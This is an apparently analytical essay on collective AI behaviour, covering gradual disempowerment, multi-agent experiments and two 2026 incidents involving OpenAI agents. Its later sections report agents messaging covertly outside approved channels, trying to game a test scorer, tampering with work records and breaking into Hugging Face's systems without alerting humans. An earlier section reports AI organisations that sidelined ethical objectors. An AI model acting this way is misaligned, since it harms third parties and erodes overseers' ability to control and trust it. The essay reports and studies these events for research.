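Slow communication limits every large organisation. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a growing company can't have everyone talk to everyone else. It relies on a hierarchy, and *The UFAI among us* observes that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly. Delays can also make a group miss its best advice. Near the end of Kasparov's game, Krush's recommendation reached the website late and the crowd chose a different move, although the crowd was probably already losing.

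AIs could ease this limit considerably. They read and write much faster than people, and a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training, whereas a new employee may need years to become an expert. But copies working on different tasks still have to tell each other what they find. They also share blind spots, so a thousand copies may be much less useful than a thousand different experts.

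The members' ability matters most for tasks that are hard to divide. If copies of a modern chess program had replaced Kasparov's opponents, they would have beaten him easily, but a single copy would have too. The improvement would therefore have come from the members' ability rather than their organisation.

Conflicts of interest between organisations would be the hardest limit to remove. If each party in Congress sent an AI to negotiate and told it to win, the two AIs would face the same payoffs as the politicians. They might find a compromise sooner or make more credible promises, but the parties' interests would still conflict.

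AIs could reduce conflict inside a company much more, which might be dangerous because the divided loyalties that make companies inefficient also restrain them. An executive may refuse to commit a profitable crime for fear of prison, and an employee may report one. AIs trained only to serve the company might do neither. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on automating corporations, compares the possible result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer land with more resources, forever.

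### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They do not assume that institutions have minds, that AI will improve suddenly or that AI systems will plot to take power. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
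2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
4. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
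5. The loss of influence will spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from automation, for instance, can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. People could therefore permanently lose control over their future, and eventually even the means to survive.

The state is the clearest example. A government that relies on human soldiers can't treat the population they come from too harshly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove both restraints.

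People's economic influence depends largely on their pay. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60 per cent and consumer spending at about 70 per cent. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer but control less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The table illustrates the difference with invented figures.

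| | Total income | Labour's share | Paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Profits or government payments could make up for lost wages. But people could become poorer even if their pay rose, because AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AIs could keep such a belief in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless case of an idea that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became training text for later models. A few lines of prompting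 could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

### Objections and replies

The argument assumes that institutions that need people treat them better. Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

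An institution's need for workers also doesn't guarantee that it will treat them well. Qatar needed huge numbers of migrant workers to build stadiums for the 2022 World Cup, but Runciman describes how little regard there was for their safety. Workers gain influence only if they can withhold their labour, and these workers had no union.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that oil revenue can replace taxes but not people. Norway still needs teachers, police officers and soldiers, so it does not show how a state would behave if it needed none of them. This reply is fair, but it also means that nobody has ever observed the condition they worry about.

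Many people would expect the public to notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against new technologies before and changed how societies used them. But Jedlička also warns that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict.

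Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition but expect it to be difficult. A country that restrained AI could fall behind its rivals, and a government with advanced surveillance might break up protests before they grew. Strikes and elections have force while institutions still need people, so resistance has a better chance if it begins before most jobs have gone.

One institution might also protect people from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

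If people own the AI companies, they may not need wages. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, pointed out that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. This shows that owning old assets does not guarantee a share of new ones. It is weaker evidence that the owners of AI companies would lose control of them, because the aristocrats were overtaken by other people, not by their own property.

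Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI systems which reliably follow their users' instructions would prevent this. Every AI could do exactly what its user asked while society as a whole moved in a direction nobody wanted, as the owners of the fish farms did without any AI. However, a trustworthy AI could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise, which the owners would have found useful.

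Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, and Zvi writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement, by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures could show human influence shrinking. To test the central claim, researchers would also have to find out whether institutions treated people worse as it shrank.

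## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Companies and states still depend on people, but groups of AI agents could eventually do much of the same work. Some researchers think many limited AI systems could together even amount to a general or superhuman intelligence that nobody set out to build.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave an early version of this idea. Drexler started from how AI systems are developed and the tasks they perform, whereas researchers had usually pictured a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. In slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler concluded that automated development of AI services is itself general intelligence. An economy that could quickly produce an AI service for any task would have general ability, even if every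 service were narrow. A wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (Pablo, 2022) describes agency as an optional capability of such services.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general. For example, to produce a report on a company's finances, one agent could plan the work, a second could search for news and company filings, a third could extract the figures, and a fourth could write code to analyse the trends, before the first writes the report. Using cheap specialists in this way could cost less than using one very capable model for everything.

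The patchwork might grow slowly or appear suddenly, for instance when someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. Developers might fail to notice it, because they would have no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Their own example would not count for much by this standard, because one agent with the search tool, the document reader and the ability to run code might write the report by itself.

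Genewein and colleagues ask whether many AGIs could form a superintelligence. The AGIs might do so as an automated company with its own goals, or as a market in which no participant understands the whole. But the researchers consider it an open question whether copies of one model can gain anything from working together. They add that today's AI groups are often efficient because their members work in parallel rather than because they specialise.

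### Groups and single agents with equal budgets

A group of ten agents normally uses far more computing than one agent, so a fair test compares the group with a single agent that has the same total computing budget, as Fan and colleagues propose.

Tran and Kiela made this kind of comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). Multi-hop questions, such as which river runs through the birthplace of the composer of *The Magic Flute*, require several facts in sequence. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one set of such questions correctly, as a single agent and as a sequence of agents. The budget is the number of thinking tokens the researchers requested.

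| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Agents in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The group clearly outperformed the single agent only on the smallest budget. Even there, their token use was not perfectly matched, because the models did not keep exactly to the requested amount. With a budget of 100 tokens, the group wrote 527 words of visible text and the single agent wrote 138, so the group may simply have done more of its thinking in its answers.

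*PACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern when Tran and Kiela's agents debated the answer. Debate was 7.7 percentage points ahead at 100 tokens, but 2.3 to 3.5 points behind at 1,000 tokens or more. *PACE* contrasts this with work by Kim and colleagues on programming tasks, where extra agents stopped helping once a single agent was already capable. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the effort of coordination and to errors that spread from one agent to the next.

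These results count against the idea that discussion generally makes models more intelligent. They are less relevant to the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on problems being too large for one agent or on agents having different tools. In these experiments, a single agent could attempt the whole question.

### Conventions among language models

Groups may also develop habits that nobody gave them. In the naming game, two players each choose a name without seeing the other's choice, and score if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of language models play it. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model were repeatedly paired at random and chose among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and could see the results of its last five games.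 Its instructions were to maximise its own score, and they did not mention a wider population.

The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four, the whole population came to use one letter, by round 15 for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched in its first game kept its letter about 99 per cent of the time, and one that had failed switched about 97 per cent of the time. A letter that is slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it, and eventually the whole population uses it.

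Populations of Llama 3.1 agents tended to settle on the letter M rather than Q, even though an agent with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By their third game, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time, and interactions within the group then amplified that lead.

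Ashery and colleagues conclude that this collective bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation. That is true when an agent is tested without a history. But the researchers traced the bias to how individual agents respond to particular histories, so a tester could find it by giving those histories to one agent. The bias is weakly emergent, but a safety test that covers only an agent's first move would miss it.

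The researchers also tested how firmly a population held to its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter once everyone had settled on one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a convention. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

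These groups can't be compared with their best member, because all the letters are equally good and an agent cannot match with itself. When the choices were Q and M, agents had to interact to agree reliably, since agents choosing independently would match only about half the time. Interaction mattered much less when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, because most of them picked A from the start, and the population settled on A. The researchers prompted agents to match their partners but didn't tell them to form a shared convention. They expected one to form, though, because a much simpler mathematical model had predicted it.

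### Is the group more than a set of separate agents?

Dividing up work requires agents to differ, unlike following a convention, which makes them more alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game that rewards differences. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing.

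Suppose ten agents have a target total of 57 and all reason in the same way. If they all say 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if they all say 6, the total of 60 is too high. They can switch between these totals forever, because ten identical numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 57, they must say different numbers, for example with three saying 5 and seven saying 6.

Riedl tested whether the group as a whole carried information that its members did not carry separately, which is the idea of synergy. One of the measures was

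*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′), summed over every agent *k*.

*V* is the group's error in this round, *V*′ is its error in the next, and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess in this round. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

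The main experiment used 600 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with an occupation and a personality. In the final third, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. After corrections for the small amount of data, the typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed a 5 per cent significance test, no more than chance would produce, so this evidence for synergy depends on pooling many groups. The game also makes some synergy likely, because the feedback depends on the total of the guesses, not on any one guess.

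The instructions had a clearer effect on how the agents coordinated. Personas made the agents' behaviour differ more consistently, and only the groups told to think about the other agents settled into a stable joint pattern. Even so, the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three versions. Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy (agents' guesses carrying the same information) did better, but neither predicted success alone.

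Riedl acknowledges that the study did not compare groups with a single agent. One agent that controlled the total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. In a preliminary experiment, each extra member reduced a group's odds of success by about 8 per cent. A group can therefore have synergy and still be worse at a task than one of its members alone. The agents affected each other only through the shared feedback, and the stable coordination appeared only when the instructions prompted it.

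*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling an AI system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome of its task. This criterion would exclude a group that scores higher only because each member contributes a separate piece of the answer.

### A society of two million agents

The agents in these games had to take part, but those on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members, can ignore each other. In the *Superminds Test*, Li and colleagues put disguised test agents on the site to see whether its members would solve problems together without anyone organising them.

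The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Working alone, two of the main models behind MoltBook's agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0 per cent and 15.7 per cent correctly. Discussions on the site reached the right answer to 0.14 per cent of the questions, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

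Only 35 questions attracted discussion. In four of these, at least one comment contained the right answer, but the discussion as a whole reached it in only three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. These numbers are too small to show that discussion did harm. Li and colleagues also gave the comments, without any explicit answers, to nine models attempting the same questions. Three models improved, five got worse and one did not change.

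Easier tasks produced similar results. In one, the test agents spread the facts needed for a school mathematics problem over several comments. Of 103 such problems, 93 received no reply from the site's own agents. The other ten received 12 attempted solutions, of which 11 were correct. In another task, agents only had to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply. The other 15 received 17 replies, of which only six continued the count correctly.

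MoltBook therefore did not beat its best members, and nobody prompted its agents to cooperate. The experiment cannot show how much interaction would help, because the agents interacted so little. The comparison was also uneven, since the single models had to answer every question while the site's agents could ignore them. The results are good evidence that a large number of capable agents is not enough, but they reveal little about what the same agents could do if they had a reason to work together.

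A much smaller experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) reports giving each of 25 agents a small square of a shared canvas and asking them to do something together. The agents produced a collage of unrelated designs. Common patterns appeared only after Auber limited how elaborately the agents could describe the canvas and added other constraints. Auber presents these experiments as preliminary.

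### More effective organisations with worse behaviour

In an organisation, each agent has a role and a reason to cooperate. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares organisations of AI agents with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks. "Less aligned" means that the organisations followed the developer's published principles for the model's behaviour less closely.

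Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy. Its agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern, and they exchanged emails to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based the scenarios on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. For example, one client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks went to a software team. One was to recommend news articles when false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

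A language model graded the proposals on business value and ethics. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles recommended or of sepsis cases missed. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the estimated difference in scores between organisations and single agents for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. A plus sign means the organisations scored higher.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
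|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations did better at business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference in the proposals' ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

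Transcripts suggest two causes. First, an agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan, whereas an agent working alone saw all of it. Second, agents that acted more ethically did not always restrain their colleagues. In the consultancy, some agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although its own program was more balanced.

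The newer model almost closed the gap in two of the three settings but left it unchanged for news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, so the effect does not occur in all AI organisations. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in organisations, and GPT-5 mini's organisations often failed to send emails in the right format.

Every member of an organisation ran the same model, so the single agent is a reasonable stand-in for the organisation's best member. By that standard, the Opus 4.1 organisations did better at business than their best member. In the main experiment, the researchers did not tell any agent to disregard ethics, but they did assign the roles and the shared goal, and they chose tasks in which unethical choices could bring an advantage.

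It is less clear how much of the business advantage required interaction between agents. The single coding agent was allowed extra steps, but these may not have fully made up for the difference in computing. Organisations also tried a wider range of approaches, so they may have found profitable and harmful plans partly by searching more. To test this, Shen and colleagues could run a single agent many times on the same total budget as an organisation and keep its most profitable plan. If that plan were as unethical as the organisation's, search alone could explain the result.

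### Copies of one model and human habits

Except on MoltBook, the groups in these experiments were mostly copies of one model. Copies have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a vote among them may repeat an error instead of correcting it. Riedl and Rosas make the related point that identical or perfectly synchronised parts can only duplicate each other's information.

Copies of a model can still behave differently, because they can receive different instructions, remember different events and make different random choices. In Riedl's preliminary experiment, groups succeeded more often when the randomness setting was higher. Such variety can help agents split a total between them, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. A group of different models with different tools would gain more from working together, but these experiments hardly tested such groups.

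Another objection is that agents may be acting out familiar social scripts instead of inventing anything, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of committees, companies and customs. One of Riedl's agents justified its guess by citing its experience of herding cattle. Agents with job titles in a consultancy may similarly follow a script for how consultants behave. Shen and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the single agent the same list of roles and asking it to imagine a discussion among them.

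Imitation is a weaker explanation for the naming games, because the mathematical model that predicted their outcome contains no human culture, only players that remember past games and try to match each other. Somebody would still have to prevent a harmful plan even if it resulted from agents imitating a human company.

To show that a group's ability comes from interaction between its members, an experiment would need several comparisons:

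- **One agent with the same total computing.** If it does as well, the group's advantage was extra computing.
- **The same number of agents working separately, with a vote or an automatic check to combine their answers.** If they do as well, communication added nothing.
- **Agents that receive messages from an unrelated discussion.** If they do as well, the content of the group's own messages did not matter.
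- **Agents with neutral labels instead of personas and job titles.** If the behaviour disappears, imitation of human roles is a likely cause.

Riedl and Rosas describe a study of people working with an AI model, and it comes close to one of these comparisons. The researchers looked separately at questions that the AI could not answer alone, so people could not succeed by copying it. People still did better on these questions with the AI than without it. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Researchers could check this by adding a group of people who try twice without the AI.

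## AI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In laboratory experiments, researchers give AI agents a game, a role or a way to exchange messages. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents had no approved way to communicate but found their own. Agents in both incidents got round restrictions, and in the second some also tampered with records of their work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

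### Messages on a forgotten wiki

The first incident began in May on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents, which were doing timed research tasks on the web, used the site to leave each other answers and advice. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues that found about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigators later found activity on other sites, and that researchers believe these agents were a separate group from those in the July incident.

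When a volunteer moderator began to delete the pages, agents adopted a shared way of naming backup copies. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, classified 4,320 revisions (31.6 per cent of the dataset) as messages passed between agents. But the overall timing of the edits showed bursts by single agents rather than coordination between agents. Both findings can be true, because an agent can post several times in a row for others to read later. Simon found no documented roles among the wiki agents, so this incident is good evidence that the agents communicated and shared conventions, but weak evidence that they formed an organisation.

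### How the July group worked

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

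An agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on a message board that other agents could see, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had the same problem, because the specified flaw in some ExploitGym tasks cannot be exploited in the way the test requires. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents began to look for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them.

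About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became an important coordinator, sending about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it, so the true share is plausibly between about 17 and 48 per cent. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

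The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, post HOLD or STOP to make others pause, or VETO a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan, then went ahead when none arrived.

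Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others, running experiments that could crash or end their own run to gather information they could never use themselves. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently ran the experiment.

Some agents objected to what the group was doing. One asked the board for consent to email a researcher about access to data, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the board and declined to take part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in, including many that noted it was outside their task. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting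 a human, and none did so.

### A false belief that nobody checked

Much of this work, which took the group days, rested on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers that the test expected without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the answer.

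Simon points out that agreement about the scorer grew even though the evidence did not. The agents learned some facts about how the scorer ran, but none showed that it read transcripts. On that question, they repeated a claim from a single document.

After one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this check, and the group sent 429 signed messages. The signatures did not help readers judge whether a claim was true, because they showed only who had made it.

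Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached technical milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. That is plausible, but nobody checked it by giving one agent the same total computing power. An agent could have done at least as well on the test by submitting the answer it already had.

### How reliable the record is

The July evidence is unusually detailed, but people have read only a small part of it. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise them. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents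 in the incident were, and say they cannot rule out that the analysis agents deliberately deceived them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators had no access to the internal research model that most of the agents ran. Even complete transcripts would leave some doubt, because a model's written reasoning does not necessarily reveal what caused its actions.

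The messages clearly show that agents issued assignments and vetoes and signed their messages, but it is much less certain how often agents obeyed a HOLD or why they joined the attack.

### Did the group meet the tests of agency?

Most of the agents sought the same kind of result, but the group did not necessarily have a goal of its own, just as a thousand students can each want to pass an exam without having a common goal. An automated analysis looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and could assign each agent several motives. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely.

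The risky experiments are better evidence of a common goal, though many of the agents that ran them thought they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and some volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own when it decided the risk to its task was too high. Still, agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. This shows a willingness to help each other, but most of them already had reason to want the project they were helping with.

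List and Pettit also require a group agent to keep its judgments consistent enough to act on. The July group sometimes managed this on a single question. When agents' virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, one theory was that they lacked memory, but the group dropped it after other agents reported restarts without a memory shortage. The group had no general procedure for checking the claims it accepted against each other. Agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work, and nobody settled these conflicts for the whole group. By this standard, small teams on the board came closer to being agents than the whole group did.

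The group coped better with changes of membership. The founder's project continued under its successor, and newcomers learned the existing conventions. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. But activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. Because so many members disappeared at once, the fall does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

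OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an earlier board on the same internal service since May, and the company erased these when it rebuilt the service in early July. New agents set up new boards within days. These agents had no record of the old board, so the new boards reflected the models' tendency to create them rather than the survival of the original group.

The last test is whether an observer could predict the group's behaviour by treating it as one agent. An observer who assumed that the group wanted to fool the scorer could have predicted much of what it did. After an agent confirmed on 11 July that attacking Hugging Face could yield private information, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Interest declined when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Kenton and colleagues' causal test is designed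 to detect this kind of change in response to what actions achieve.

However, the same shift would occur among many separate agents that each wanted to pass and read the same messages. Treating the group as one agent also leads to some wrong predictions, since a single agent would not need to prove its identity to itself, press itself to keep a promise or ignore its own request to pause. Jørgensen and colleagues measured which description predicts better for their simulated countries, but nobody has done so for these agents.

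### More than a crowd, less than a company

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, takes a position between these descriptions. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored text, from "the Board", the social order that the agents created by using it. Through many small exchanges, agents produced conventions and commitments, which then became reasons for other agents to act. His clearest example is the agent that tried to delay its risky experiment. Its original task alone does not explain what it did. We also need to know what it had promised and who reminded it.

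Grinbaum therefore thinks the Board was more than a collection of individual behaviours but less than a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing, its boundaries were unclear, and it had no unified way to make decisions or be held responsible. He compares it to queues and markets, which also constrain the people who form them. The comparison supports his claim that the Board was less than a corporate agent, since a queue has no goals even though people obey its rules and may scold someone who jumps it.

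He also argues that people make sense of such events by turning many actors into a single character. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), for example, reported that the agents "built an organization" and that a new boss assigned jobs across the swarm. That "boss" sent about a tenth of the assignments made while it was active and was not the main coordinator of the attack.

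Simon compares the agents to people in disasters. When earthquakes or attacks cut off normal communication, people gather on whatever channel still works, where they form new groups, invent conventions and help strangers. Simon argues that the agents in both incidents did something similar and formed a social network rather than just a message board. This explanation doesn't require the group to have a mind. It also distinguishes coordinating well from holding accurate beliefs and from staying within authorised limits. The July agents sometimes coordinated well but failed at the other two.

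A shared and pressing task might also explain why these agents cooperated while those on MoltBook mostly ignored each other. But such a task is not enough by itself. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining what each of them knows. The agents communicated a lot, but groups of 50 or more failed all of the hardest tasks.

The disaster comparison is better at describing what the agents did than at explaining why. The two incidents also don't independently confirm a general pattern, because the same company developed the agents in both. Comparing the two, Simon finds that the July incident supports some parts of the analogy, such as self-sacrifice, that the wiki does not.

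### Similar models with similar tasks

A simpler explanation is that the July agents behaved alike because about 95 per cent of them ran the same internal research model and most were stuck on the same kind of task. Laboratory experiments had already shown that copies of one model can settle on a convention without any plan. On the July board, two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The first mailbox received no messages, but other agents copied the second.

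Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to each other with an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, agents exchanged information through improvised channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the July board.

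Attempts to reproduce parts of the incident support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions included a sentence saying they had been trained to collaborate. The study calls this crude evidence, since an instruction is not the same as training. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began to coordinate when a single line in their configuration listed a shared message board. Because the agents already had a channel, the experiment shows how readily they used it but not how they would have found or created one.

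This explanation accounts well for how the group began, but not for everything that followed. People on a street who open their umbrellas when rain starts do so without influencing each other, whereas the July agents did influence each other. One agent had stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, and it resumed after another posted "GO". Agents with the same model also took on different roles because they had different budgets and had read different messages.

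Agents with a common origin can still be organised. Soldiers with the same training form an army, and the training helps them do so. The agents' similarity therefore weakens the claim that they invented their social behaviour from nothing, but it does not show that they acted separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents' convergence on a board cannot by itself show how it came about.

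### Unintended by whom?

OpenAI did not design or want the July group, but it had trained its models to collaborate. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, which was an early warning sign. The people who led the company's response to the early July outage did not know how significant this was.

The agents intended many of the individual steps. The founder meant to ask for help, and its successor meant to delegate. Agents called themselves a "collective" or "swarm", so many took part knowingly, as Pettit requires of people in a group agent. Yet none is known to have planned the whole organisation. The founder thought that they had all discovered messaging at the same time and did not realise how far its message had prompted the others. Grinbaum finds a long series of requests, replies and copied habits in the published record, but no founding agreement.

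### Evidence that could settle the question

Existing records could resolve some of the uncertainty. Simon proposes classifying the messages to find out how often agents corrected a false claim and how often they repeated it. Researchers could do this now with the public wiki data, but OpenAI controls the July transcripts. The same records could show how often agents obeyed a HOLD or VETO when doing so harmed their own chances. Frequent obedience in such cases would support Grinbaum's view that the rules had authority of their own.

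The remaining questions need experiments in a securely isolated setting. Researchers could give the same tasks to models with and without training in collaboration, and to groups that mix models from different developers. If only similar models with that training organised themselves, the simpler explanation would be much stronger. To test for a common goal, researchers could tell some agents midway that their own tasks had already passed. Agents that left would have been cooperating for their own benefit. If most stayed and continued the group's project, their individual tasks could not explain why. Researchers could also remove a coordinator and leave the other agents in place, which would separate two changes that happened together on 12 July.

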